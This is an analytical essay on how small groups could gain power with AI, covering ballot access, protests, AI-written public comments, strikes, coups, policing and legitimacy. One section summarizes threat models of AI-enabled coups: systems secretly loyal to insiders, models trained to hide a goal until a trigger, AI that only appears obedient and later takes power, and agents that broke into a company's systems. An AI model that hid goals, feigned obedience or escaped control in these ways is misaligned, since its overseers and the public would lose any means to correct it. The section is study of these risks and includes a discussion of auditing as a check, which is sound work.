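Readers can use AI as well. An employer with 63 applicants could have an AI system test all of them, and a funder could use one to look for good ideas among unknown researchers. If checking becomes quick and easy enough, nobody needs to rely on familiar names to save time. This should work best for claims a machine can test, such as a reported flaw in a program, because the checker can run the program. It helps less with the clinic's question about repairs in three years, because a new group has little past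 behaviour for the AI to examine.

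## Elections, protests and strikes as power counted in people

Election officials count ballots, and the law gives each voter only one. A small group can use AI to find and persuade voters, but it can't use AI to cast extra votes.

Many places also require a minimum number of supporters before a proposal or a party can go on the ballot. A group that wants to put a new law to California's voters in 2026 needs valid signatures from 546,651 registered voters. Ten people with AI can draft the law in a day, and they can pay firms to collect signatures in the street. At $10 a signature, the minimum would cost about $5.5 million, plus extra signatures to replace those that officials reject. A group with enough money can therefore get a proposal onto the ballot, but paying people to vote for it is a crime.

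### Parties built around AI

An artists' collective founded Denmark's Synthetic Party in 2022, with a chatbot called Leader Lars as its figurehead. The party took its programme from the writings of fringe parties and hoped to represent the many Danes who don't vote. It needed 20,182 signatures to stand in that year's general election, and Vice reported in October that it had four.

Getting onto the ballot is much easier in Britain, where a candidate for parliament needs ten signatures and a £500 deposit. In July 2024 the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", a chatbot that would discuss policy with residents, and promised to vote in parliament as they wished. He received 179 votes, or 0.3%, and lost his deposit because candidates need at least 5% to get it back.

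Japan's Team Mirai did far better. Its founder, Takahiro Anno, is an AI engineer and science fiction writer who ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 and used a chatbot to answer voters' questions. According to *Team Mirai*, he came fifth with 154,638 votes, and the volunteers and engineers around him became a party in May 2025. Two months later the party won 1,517,890 votes (2.6%) and one seat in the upper house.

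To enter that election's national list vote, a new party needed at least ten candidates. The deposit was ¥6 million for each list candidate and ¥3 million for each local district candidate, so the minimum total was ¥33 million, or about $220,000, which a few people could raise. The result made the next election easier, because a party with a seat and at least 2% of the vote gets public funding and may submit lists with any number of candidates.

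In February 2026 Team Mirai won 11 of the 465 seats in Japan's lower house. Jiji Press' *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)* (2026) shows that all 11 came from party lists rather than local districts. Two of the 11 had been won by the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, which had too few candidates left on its lists to fill all its seats. Asia News Network's *Japan's ruling party cedes 14 Lower House seats to other parties* reports that the surplus seats went by law to other parties.

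Three parties are too few to show that voters accept people who use AI but reject AI that runs for office, and these three differed in too many other ways. The Synthetic Party was partly an art project. Team Mirai had a well-known founder and opposed a cut in the consumption tax that most of its rivals promised. Voting systems also mattered, since Anno would have lost his deposit with 2.6% of the vote in a British constituency. Whatever AI contributed to Team Mirai's success, the party still had to persuade a million and a half people to vote for it before it got its first seat.

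### Crowds and the 3.5% figure

Many activists aim for protests of 3.5% of the population, although there is no set size a protest must reach to succeed. The figure comes from research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Nonviolent campaigns also had about 150,000 more participants on average.

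Chenoweth later calculated the share of the country's population that took part at each campaign's peak, and found that no campaign above 3.5% had failed. In a country of 10 million, that is 350,000 active participants. Ten people with AI could send a personal appeal to everyone, but if one person in 50 turned up, the crowd would be only 200,000. To reach 3.5%, the organizers would need those people to bring friends.

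In a 2020 update, Chenoweth listed two campaigns that failed despite passing 3.5%: Brunei in 1962, with about 4% of the population, and Bahrain from 2011, with about 6%, where Saudi and Emirati forces came to the monarchy's aid. The other 16 campaigns above 3.5% succeeded, but with only 18 cases, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 99%. Campaigns that peaked between 1% and 3.5% succeeded about 61% of the time, so 3.5% does not seem to be a special threshold, and most successful campaigns never reached it.

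Large crowds and success may also go together because both can result from a government's weakness. Joining a protest becomes safer and more attractive when a government is about to fall. A group that brought 350,000 people into the streets against a secure government therefore couldn't count on the same success rate.

Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that about 65% succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% after 2010. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population to 1.3% over the same period. Smaller crowds probably explain part of the decline, but Chenoweth also notes that governments have learned how to divide movements, and that movements rely more on marches and online organizing. These changes happened at the same time, so the figures can't show how much each mattered.

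### When a march is easy to organize

In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci offers a reason why organizing online might weaken protests. She argues that governments care about a march mainly for what it shows about the movement's capacities to change how the public sees an issue, to disrupt ordinary life, and to threaten politicians' careers.

About 250,000 people came to the March on Washington in 1963. The organizers had arranged buses, food, toilets and a sound system by telephone and post, and many had spent years working together. A politician could infer that the same people would be able to run a boycott or get voters to the polls. Today a few people can attract a crowd of that size with social media, so the crowd is much weaker evidence of what its organizers can do next.

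A movement also learned how to make decisions during the preparation. Tufekci describes the 2013 occupation of Gezi Park in Istanbul, where protesters had gathered quickly and without leaders. They had no agreed way to choose someone to negotiate with the government, and though they could keep protesting as they had begun, they found it hard to change tactics. AI could book the buses and draft a negotiating position, but protesters would still have to accept somebody as their representative.

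Tufekci's cases show that some movements grew fast and then stalled, but they do not show whether slower organizing would have worked better. Fast organizing does not always fail, since Nepal's government fell in September 2025 within days of protests that young people had organized largely online.

Better evidence on cause comes from the rallies of the Tea Party, an American conservative movement that held its first big day of protest in April 2009. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared places where rain kept people at home that day with otherwise similar places where it didn't rain. The rain had nothing to do with local politics, so the comparison could isolate the effect of the protests. They found that each additional protester brought the Republicans between 7 and 14 more votes in the 2010 elections.

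One explanation is that the rallies recruited people who went on to organize others. If so, a movement can build some of its capacity after the first march. The Tea Party also had help that a new group may not get, from established organizations and a television network.

### Letters from people who didn't write them

A rally needs people to attend in person, but officials often learn what the public thinks from letters and emails, where they see only names. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators notice when AI writes these messages. In 2020 they sent about 32,000 emails, presented as coming from citizens, to more than 7,000 American state legislators. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote some of the emails and students wrote the rest.

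Legislators answered 17.3% of the students' emails and 15.4% of GPT-3's. Kreps and Kriner assigned the emails at random, so the small gap is probably due to the writing, and current models write much better than GPT-3. A legislator who counts emails to gauge opinion would have counted nearly all of these as coming from constituents, though a reply doesn't mean that the email changed a vote.

Large-scale forgery began before such models existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments it received were fake. Broadband companies had paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents each.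 A 19-year-old student had used simple software to submit another 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality.

The Commission repealed the rule, but there is little sign that the fake comments decided the outcome. Its chairman had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived, and American agencies are supposed to weigh the content of comments, not their number. Ryan Singel of Stanford set aside the form letters and found about 800,000 comments with unique wording, of which 99.7% opposed the repeal. His method worked because the fake comments mostly repeated the same phrases. With a current model, the student could have worded each of the 7.7 million comments differently.

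The recent case in southern California is harder to judge. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people, voted on rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The district gets a handful of comments on most agenda items, but it got more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

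The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026) reports that agency insiders believe the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick, said the platform had made the ultimate difference, though he stands to gain from that claim. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* describes other pressures on the board. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, according to Klink, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court. At least two members would have had to vote differently for the rules to pass, and nobody has shown that the emails changed any member's vote.

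It isn't clear how many of the emails were fake, either. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders and only five answered. Two confirmed their emails and three knew nothing about them. Five answers are consistent with a fake share anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and people whose names were misused may be more likely to reply. One email thanked the agency's head for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. CiviClick's chief executive denies that the company used AI in this campaign. He says it contacted more than half a million people. If so, 20,000 emails would mean that about one in 25 took part.

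### How officials check for people

An agency could phone everyone who comments to check that they are real, but at five minutes a call, 20,000 comments would take one employee about 42 weeks. Small councils have less time. In KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026), state senator Christopher Cabaldon asks how a council could find three or four real people among 30,000 automated comments within 48 hours.

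Cabaldon responded with a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems don't count as persons under California's laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. The law forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. People may still use AI for their own letters if they don't send far more than an ordinary person would. Agencies may use software that detects AI-made content.

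Detection software checks whether AI wrote a letter, but what matters is whether the letter is forged. The software might flag a resident who asked a chatbot to improve her letter, but miss a forged letter that a person typed. If CiviClick's denial is true, the new ban wouldn't have applied to its campaign, even if some of the letters were forged. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) records a related objection from Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, which argued before the final amendments that the bill hindered participation without doing much about fraud.

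Checking who sends a comment would address forgery more directly. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) reports that the Bay Area's air regulator, which faced a similar campaign, has indicated it may take comments through a website instead of email. South Coast is also considering a secure portal. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) proposes a more general solution, in which people use anonymous tokens, based on biometric data such as an eye scan, to prove they are human. A group could still pay people to lend it their tokens, but the cost would rise with the number of tokens, as it does with signatures.

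AI can still make participation easier for real people. In Britain, a service called Objector finds grounds for objecting to a planning application and writes the letter within minutes. If 300 residents each send such a letter, the council has heard from 300 real people, but it can't tell how much each of them cares, because the letters took so little effort.

### Strikes

A strike's power depends on how much work stops when the strikers leave. Suppose a port with 1,000 workers loses $1 million for every day it is closed, and the union pays each striker $200 a day. The strike costs the union $200,000 a day and the port five times as much. Now suppose machines take over 90% of the work. If they can run without the remaining 100 workers, a strike by those workers costs the port only about $100,000 a day. But if the machines stop without those workers to repair them, automation has moved the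 power to a smaller group, because 100 repairers can close the whole port at a cost to their union of only $20,000 a day.

Even without AI, employers have beaten large strikes when they could find replacements. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers walked out. President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who hadn't joined the strike kept many of the planes flying. When tens of thousands of American dockworkers struck in October 2024, ports from Maine to Texas closed, and three days later the employers agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years. Because the ports still needed them, the dockworkers could also bargain over automation, and the final contract keeps out fully automated machinery.

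Drago and Laine expect that kind of leverage to disappear across the economy. The Intelligence Curse argues that governments and companies look after people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those in power, whether by voting or by revolt. If AI does the work, governments and companies will no longer need people for taxes or profits. Governments would then resemble oil states, which can raise money without a healthy and educated workforce. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their revenue as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of it in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

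The comparison with oil rests mostly on correlations. Countries with a lot of oil tend to have worse governments, but poor institutions may also leave a country with little to sell except oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic.

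Drago and Laine discuss Norway as an important exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its voters got a large share of the benefit. If this example carries over to AI, votes can protect people whose labour has lost its value, provided they had the vote before that happened. Labour unions already use their members' votes to seek such protection. On the day he signed SB 1159, Newsom also signed laws that stop employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire someone and require them to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, according to Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The state's labour federation had pressed for these protections, though that alone doesn't prove that its members' votes secured them.

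*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a reply to Drago and Laine, favours citizens' assemblies, whose members are ordinary people chosen by lot. A small group would find it hard to pack an assembly of 100 people, because it couldn't choose the members. However, a government that no longer needs its citizens' work could ignore the assembly, as it could an election result.

People without votes or scarce skills may still be able to threaten revolt. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year, and each was ruled by one autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute the generosity of rulers such as Oman's to a credible danger of revolt.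 The contrast suggests that large numbers of people can have power even where the state doesn't need their labour, though the two countries may differ in many other ways. Drago and Laine doubt that this power would last, because AI could spot a revolt early and cheap armed drones could put it down without soldiers, who might refuse to shoot.

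## Historical studies of coups, policing and enforcement

Rulers have long had to worry that their soldiers might refuse to shoot. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the philosopher David Hume asked how so few people govern so many when force is always on the side of the governed. He answered that governments rest on opinion, meaning what people believe about who has the right to rule and what they gain from being governed. Hume wrote that a sultan might drive his subjects like beasts, but he had to lead his guards like men, by their opinion.

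A ruler can therefore manage without most people's consent as long as a smaller number keep obeying. Coups show who these people are, because everyone with a weapon may have to choose a side within hours. Powell and Thyne (2011), whose list of coups many researchers use, count only attempts by elites within the state apparatus. By that definition, outsiders who want to overthrow a government have to use some means other than a coup.

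### What officers do during a coup

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, and interviewed officers who had lived through several of them in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of these officers told Singh their politics had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and felt responsible for their soldiers. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* summarizes Singh's conclusion that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others do and has to guess what that will be. This makes it different from a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins.

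Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, turn this idea into a model that they can estimate from data. Suppose 100 officers must each decide whether to join a coup. An officer who joins a successful coup gains b, one who joins a failed coup loses k, and one who stays out gets nothing. If P is the chance of success, joining is worthwhile when

P × b > (1 − P) × k, or equivalently P > k/(b + k).

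If each of 100 officers would lose three times as much by joining a failed coup as he would gain by joining a successful one, he joins only if he thinks the chance of success is above 75%. Each officer has his own estimate of the government's strength. When these estimates are very accurate, an officer who is exactly undecided can't tell whether his colleagues are slightly more or less optimistic than he is, so he considers any number of them equally likely to join. If the coup needs 25 officers, he therefore sees a 75% chance that enough will join, which is the chance he requires. The coup succeeds if it needs 25 officers or fewer and fails if it needs more, even though all 100 would gain from its success. If each officer would lose only as much from failure as he would gain from success, the limit would be 50.

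The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed in this way. Top military commanders supported it, and according to Singh, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side spread the impression that officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. Orbach writes that the plotters became almost certain their troops would disobey, and that they cancelled an attack on the parliament at the last moment.

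Singh found that coups succeed more often when their leaders have a higher rank. Singh's dataset has 471 attempts, 238 of them successful, according to *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021). That paper uses its own data for 1950 to 2017 and divides plotters by whether they already belonged to the political elite, which isn't quite the same as rank. Colonel Nasser, for example, led Egypt's 1952 coup from outside the elite but was a member of the ruling junta when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954. Officers inside the elite succeeded in 76.4% of 191 attempts, and other officers in 29% of 286.

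Singh's explanation is that senior officers can more easily convince others that the coup has already won. Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, objects that senior officers may simply command more force. But colonels and majors usually run the fighting units, and Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that the officers with the least firepower have the highest success rate.

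Capozza gives a different reason for caution: plotters choose when to strike. Suppose a defence minister would lose three times as much from a failed coup as he would gain from a successful one, while a captain would gain three times as much as he would lose. The minister would need a 75% chance of success to justify an attempt, compared with 25% for the captain. Some of the gap between 76% and 29% may therefore come from how much each kind of plotter has to lose. The same reasoning would explain why the success rate has stayed fairly stable while attempts have become rarer, although Baker and colleagues note that stronger governments or weaker motives could also have reduced attempts.

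Orbach accepts that coordination matters but thinks Singh underrates belief. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some senior officers sympathized with them. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the uprising. Since even the rebels regarded his authority as divine, nobody important could go on supporting them. Their belief fits Hume's idea of opinion about the right to rule. This shared belief also made coordination easy, because every officer knew which side the others would take.

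### South Korea's six hours of martial law

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. As elected head of state and commander of the armed forces, he already controlled what plotters usually have to capture. But the Assembly could end martial law by majority vote, and whether it did depended on who reached the chamber first.

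Several officers slowed the soldiers down without openly rebelling. According to later testimony, a colonel in the command that protects Seoul withheld clearance for the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes, and another colonel told reinforcements not to cross the bridge towards the Assembly. Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, testified that Yoon phoned and ordered him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, and that he didn't do so. Yoon denied giving the order. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present, out of 300, voted to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to end it before dawn.

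When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the National Assembly's quick vote to lift martial law to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. It is unclear how the night would have ended if the troops' helicopters had arrived on time, because a crowd was also blocking the way, aides had barricaded the doors, and the operation was badly prepared. But the delays made the vote easier, and they took far less courage than a mutiny. An officer who asks for written confirmation hasn't yet disobeyed anyone, and he gains time to see which side is winning.

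Officers also had reason to worry about obeying. Prosecutors later charged several commanders, including Kwak, for their part in the operation. In the model, k applies both to those who help a president break the law and to those who join a coup against him.

### The arithmetic of control

A group that takes over a government then has to control the country. James Quinlivan of the research organization RAND compared past operations in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). In the hardest cases, such as the British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland, there were about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 residents. That figure became a rule of thumb, and the US Army and Marine Corps repeated it in their 2006 manual on fighting insurgents.

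For a country of 10 million people, the rule gives 200,000 soldiers and police. If AI and drones let each person do the work of ten, the ruler would still need 20,000. Split into three shifts, that is fewer than 7,000 on duty at a time, or about one for every 1,500 residents. For a group of 50 to be enough, each member would have to do the work of 4,000 people.

The rule has a weak basis. Quinlivan had few cases, and neither Malaya nor Northern Ireland shows that 15 per 1,000 would have failed. The military historian John McGrath studied a different set of operations in *Boots on the Ground* (2006) and arrived at about 13 per 1,000. In *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman examined 171 campaigns since the First World War and found no reliable threshold at 20 or anywhere else. Governments also send more troops where resistance is stronger, so it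 is hard to tell from past campaigns how much the troops achieved.

| Security personnel per 1,000 residents | Needed for 10 million people | After a tenfold saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (Quinlivan's hardest cases) | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 13 (McGrath) | 130,000 | 13,000 |
| 2.5 (roughly the level of American police) | 25,000 | 2,500 |

The last row is lower because most people in a peaceful country accept the police and report crimes to them. Moving from the first row to the last reduces the number of people needed by almost as much as a tenfold gain from machines does. Legitimacy therefore substitutes for a great deal of technology, but a group that has just seized power is unlikely to have much legitimacy.

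The ratios come from human forces, and machines may be better at some tasks than at others. Cameras can watch a street all day at little cost, but a person or machine still has to go to the address and make the arrest. If machines cut the work of watching tenfold but not the work of making arrests, the total might not fall much.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the need for human supporters, so that a single person might be able to stage a coup, even in an established democracy. In Baker and colleagues' model, this would reduce the number of officers a coup needs to zero, so officers' doubts about one another would no longer matter. The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and that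 can control robots able to replace soldiers. Forethought describes such AI as much more advanced than the systems of 2025.

The people best placed to attempt such a coup are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects, all of them insiders. They could do it in three ways, which may also reinforce one another:

- They could openly make an AI workforce loyal to themselves.
- They could build AI that appears to serve an institution but is secretly loyal to them.
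- They could keep the most powerful AI for their own use.

A head of state can easily justify making military AI openly loyal to him, because the armed forces are already supposed to obey him. Forethought imagines military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear instructions about which comes first. Generals and legislators would presumably notice this and object, but Forethought expects a war or the threat of one could lead a country to deploy the robots anyway.

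The war in Ukraine shows how strong such pressure is, but also that today's machines are far from replacing an army. In April 2026 President Zelensky said that Ukrainian forces had for the first time taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. Such machines keep soldiers out of the line of fire, but people still operate many of them remotely, and people also repair them and supply them with batteries and ammunition. Any of these people could refuse to help in a coup, just as the few people who repair an automated port could close it.

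Replacing soldiers with robots could also make coups harder. In Singh's account, soldiers join the side they expect to win, but a robot that reliably refused unlawful orders would refuse them whatever the other robots did. Forethought recommends training AI systems to do this. But it is often unclear whether an order is lawful when it arrives. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law in some circumstances, and the court took four months to rule that Yoon had violated it. The officers who stalled didn't have to decide that night whether their orders were lawful. Designers could also make robots wait for confirmation, but armies don't want weapons that respond slowly in battle.

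An AI system's secret loyalty would avoid this debate because nobody outside the plot would know about it. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until a certain signal appears. According to Forethought, that deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, and inserting it took a lot of technical work that colleagues might notice. If AI did this work for a chief executive, no colleague would need to know. Each generation of systems could pass the loyalty to the next, and the company could eventually sell a system with that loyalty to the army.

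Whether inspectors would catch this depends partly on what they can see. In a test Anthropic published in March 2025, four teams tried to find a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Three found it, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internal workings or training data. The test supports Forethought's recommendation that auditors get such access, but the model was much less capable than the systems in the argument and wasn't trying to protect an accomplice. Buying military AI from several suppliers would add another check, since a plotter would have to corrupt more than one of them.

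Exclusive access requires a large lead over everyone else. A company chief with much better AI than the army might take over the army's machines by hacking them, or secretly build his own force. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, and Forethought expects AI that improves itself to widen the lead of whoever builds it first. But several companies currently compete, and open models are not far behind. Building a secret army also takes factories, metal and electricity, which are harder to hide than software. Forethought answers that a dominant company could build the factories openly for ordinary products and then switch them to weapons. But customers, suppliers and the government would have to tolerate a company of that size until then.

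These arguments all assume that AI does what its owner wants. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 show that current AI doesn't always obey. A plotter who knew this would be taking a big risk. Forethought agrees that obviously unreliable AI would deter people from attempting a coup, but points out that a plotter could also be fooled by AI that only seemed obedient. Such a coup might succeed at first, and the AI might then take power from the person who started it.

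A plotter wouldn't need 20,000 robots on the first day of a coup. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The plotter would need the larger force afterwards, when people stop paying taxes or going to work. Forethought also expects AI workers to make strikes ineffective. This is plausible only if machines can by then run the power stations, ports and farms, which is a much stronger assumption than that they can occupy a few buildings.

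Forethought hopes that contracts will help, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service alone. A dispute in the United States tested this in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the measures in court. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said kept humans responsible for the use of force.

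One company's refusal therefore limited how the government could use that company's AI, but did not prevent it from getting AI elsewhere. The refusal also made the disagreement public, which may be more useful against a coup, because soldiers, judges and legislators who hear about such demands early have time to learn what the others think of the demands.

### Armed groups outside the state

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) consider what AI could do for violent outsiders, who have no army and no legal claim to one. They calculate the expected harm from terrorism by multiplying the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the damage per successful attack. They think AI's help with planning will probably increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. They are less sure that it will increase the damage, because major physical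 barriers remain even with a better plan.

If attempts and success rates each rose by half while the damage per successful attack stayed the same, expected harm would be 2.25 times as high. These increases are hypothetical, and Kempkey and colleagues warn that their judgements concern only the direction of change, not its size. They also assume that such groups will get access to capable AI.

Groups now gain much of their skill from people who have fought. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Kempkey and colleagues attribute what has spread between conflicts so far to human skill rather than AI. The cartels also had money, weapons and members before they had drones, so their attacks don't show what a few people with a chatbot could do.

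A violent group can have power without governing, for example if a mayor obeys it out of fear. Controlling a place takes more people. By Quinlivan's rule, it would take 1,000 soldiers and police to control a town of 50,000 whose residents resist. Kempkey and colleagues think AI might one day help scattered groups work together without the decades of training, funding and supplies that such networks have needed. They have the least confidence in this part of their analysis because it has no precedent.

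Outsiders can also win when the government's own forces stop fighting. In 2021 the Taliban had perhaps 75,000 fighters, while the Afghan government claimed about 300,000 soldiers and police, many of whom existed only on paper. As American troops withdrew, officers and governors began to expect a Taliban victory. Several provincial capitals surrendered with little or no resistance, and Kabul fell on 15 August, nine days after the first provincial capital. Singh's reasoning about officers fits these surrenders well, but the Taliban had fought for almost 20 years before people expected them to win.

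### Courts, bailiffs and software

Most small groups don't want anything like this. They need force only when someone breaks an agreement, and the state will provide it for a small fee. Suppose the debt collectors win a judgment against a builder who owes £4,000, and he still doesn't pay. In England they can ask the court to take the money from his bank account or wages, or to send bailiffs to seize his goods. Three founders can use the same bailiffs as a bank without having to command anyone themselves.

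In 2025, a small claim in England that went to trial took almost a year to get there. AI could lengthen the wait if creditors use it to file more claims. Creditors also can't collect from a builder who has no money or assets.

Two companies can avoid the courts at first by having a private arbitrator settle their disputes. The arbitrator's decision, called an award, is binding, but the arbitrator has no bailiffs. If the loser refuses to pay, the winner has to ask a court to enforce the award in a country where the loser has property. The New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in more than 170 countries to enforce foreign awards, with some exceptions.

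Even this may not be enough against a strong opponent. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to the former majority shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that Russia had broken up. Russia fought the award in the Dutch courts until it lost its last appeal there in October 2025. The shareholders have had excellent lawyers for two decades, but they have no one who can make Russia pay. They still have to find Russian property abroad that a court is willing to seize, and the law protects embassies and much other state property.

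Software can enforce some agreements without a court. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that transfers digital money when set conditions are met. The hearing-aid makers could put the $12 million for the factory into such a program, which would release it on delivery. The factory wouldn't have to trust them to pay, because they would no longer control the money.

The arrangement works only for what is inside the program. The group would have to find the $12 million before selling any hearing aids, whereas a factory that can sue may be willing to wait for payment. The program can't check whether the devices work, so the two sides must agree on an inspector. And if the factory takes a deposit and then refuses to begin, the program can't make its workers start the machines.

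Property titles in software have the same limit. Suppose a digital token represents a house in Leeds, and the owner sells the token while a tenant who has stopped paying rent still lives in the house. The buyer could program an electronic lock to keep her out, but in England it is generally a crime to evict a tenant without a court order. To get possession lawfully, the buyer has to persuade a judge, who may give more weight to the official land register than to the token. If the tenant still won't leave, bailiffs have to remove her in person.

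Even purely digital property depends on what people accept. In June 2016 someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by programs on the Ethereum blockchain, and moved about $50 million in digital currency. Some users argued that the transfer should stand because the code had allowed it. A month later, most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers switched to a new version of the record that returned the money, while a minority kept the old one, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. No court or police force took part. Each operator had a reason to use the version they expected others to use, which is much the same problem that Singh's officers faced.

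## Case studies of groups seeking recognition

Ethereum's dissenters could keep their own version of the record, an option the losing side in a lawsuit or an election doesn't have. Governments and courts need people to accept decisions they dislike. They can't force everyone to do so, so they depend on legitimacy, meaning that people accept their right to decide.

Somaliland, the Honduran zone Próspera, and the protesters who brought down Nepal's government in September 2025 each had abilities well beyond their formal standing. These three recent cases were chosen for that mismatch, so they can show that something is possible but not how often it happens. AI was not decisive in any of them.

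### Why people accept decisions

*Politics as a Vocation* (Weber, 1919) gives three grounds on which people accept a ruler's right to command. They obey a king because their parents did, a prophet or party leader because they believe in that person, and an official because the law gives her the post. A new group has no tradition behind it, so it needs either a leader people believe in or authority under a law, usually one made by somebody else.

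Weber added that people also obey out of fear, hope of reward and self-interest. A ruler also needs staff, who stay loyal for pay and honour, and the money, buildings and weapons the staff work with. AI could do much of the staff's paperwork, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to think the ruler has a right to rule.

The psychologist Tom Tyler looked for such reasons among ordinary citizens. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about their dealings with police and courts and about how often they broke minor laws, such as speeding and littering laws. He interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who saw the authorities as legitimate reported obeying the law more often, even after Tyler controlled for how likely they thought they were to be punished. Their view of the authorities depended more on whether they felt fairly treated than on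 whether they got the result they wanted.

These are people's own reports about small offences in a city whose institutions were already well established. Law-abiding people may also think better of the police. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research in 2017 and found that it had not established that fair treatment causes people to obey. If Tyler is right, though, a new group can't win legitimacy just by making good decisions, because people also care how it made them and whether it listened.

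Legitimacy is different from popularity. A tenant who despises a judge may still leave the flat when the judge orders it, while a singer with 50 million fans has no authority to fine them. Recognition is different from both, because states, courts and banks can grant or refuse it for their own reasons, whatever the people under a government believe.

### Somaliland

Somaliland, a British protectorate, became independent on 26 June 1960. Abdi writes in *Israel's Recognition Of Somaliland* that 35 states recognized it, but five days later it merged with the former Italian colony to its south to form Somalia. Somaliland declared independence again in 1991, after a civil war, and has since had its own government, currency and security forces.

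Somaliland's legitimacy at home came partly from tradition and partly from law. Abdi counts seven major peace conferences between 1991 and 1997, which made nearly all their decisions by consensus, and four general elections since 2001. But in 2023, local clan forces who wanted to be part of Somalia drove Somaliland's army out of Las Anod, an eastern city inside the borders Somaliland claims.

For 34 years, no member of the United Nations recognized Somaliland. In *Somaliland*, written for a pro-Israel advocacy group, Schetzer (2026) argues that the territory meets all four criteria of the Montevideo Convention of 1933: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to deal with other states. Under the convention, a state's political existence doesn't depend on recognition. The African Union rejects Somaliland's claim to statehood, largely because it wants to keep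 existing borders and fears encouraging other separatists.

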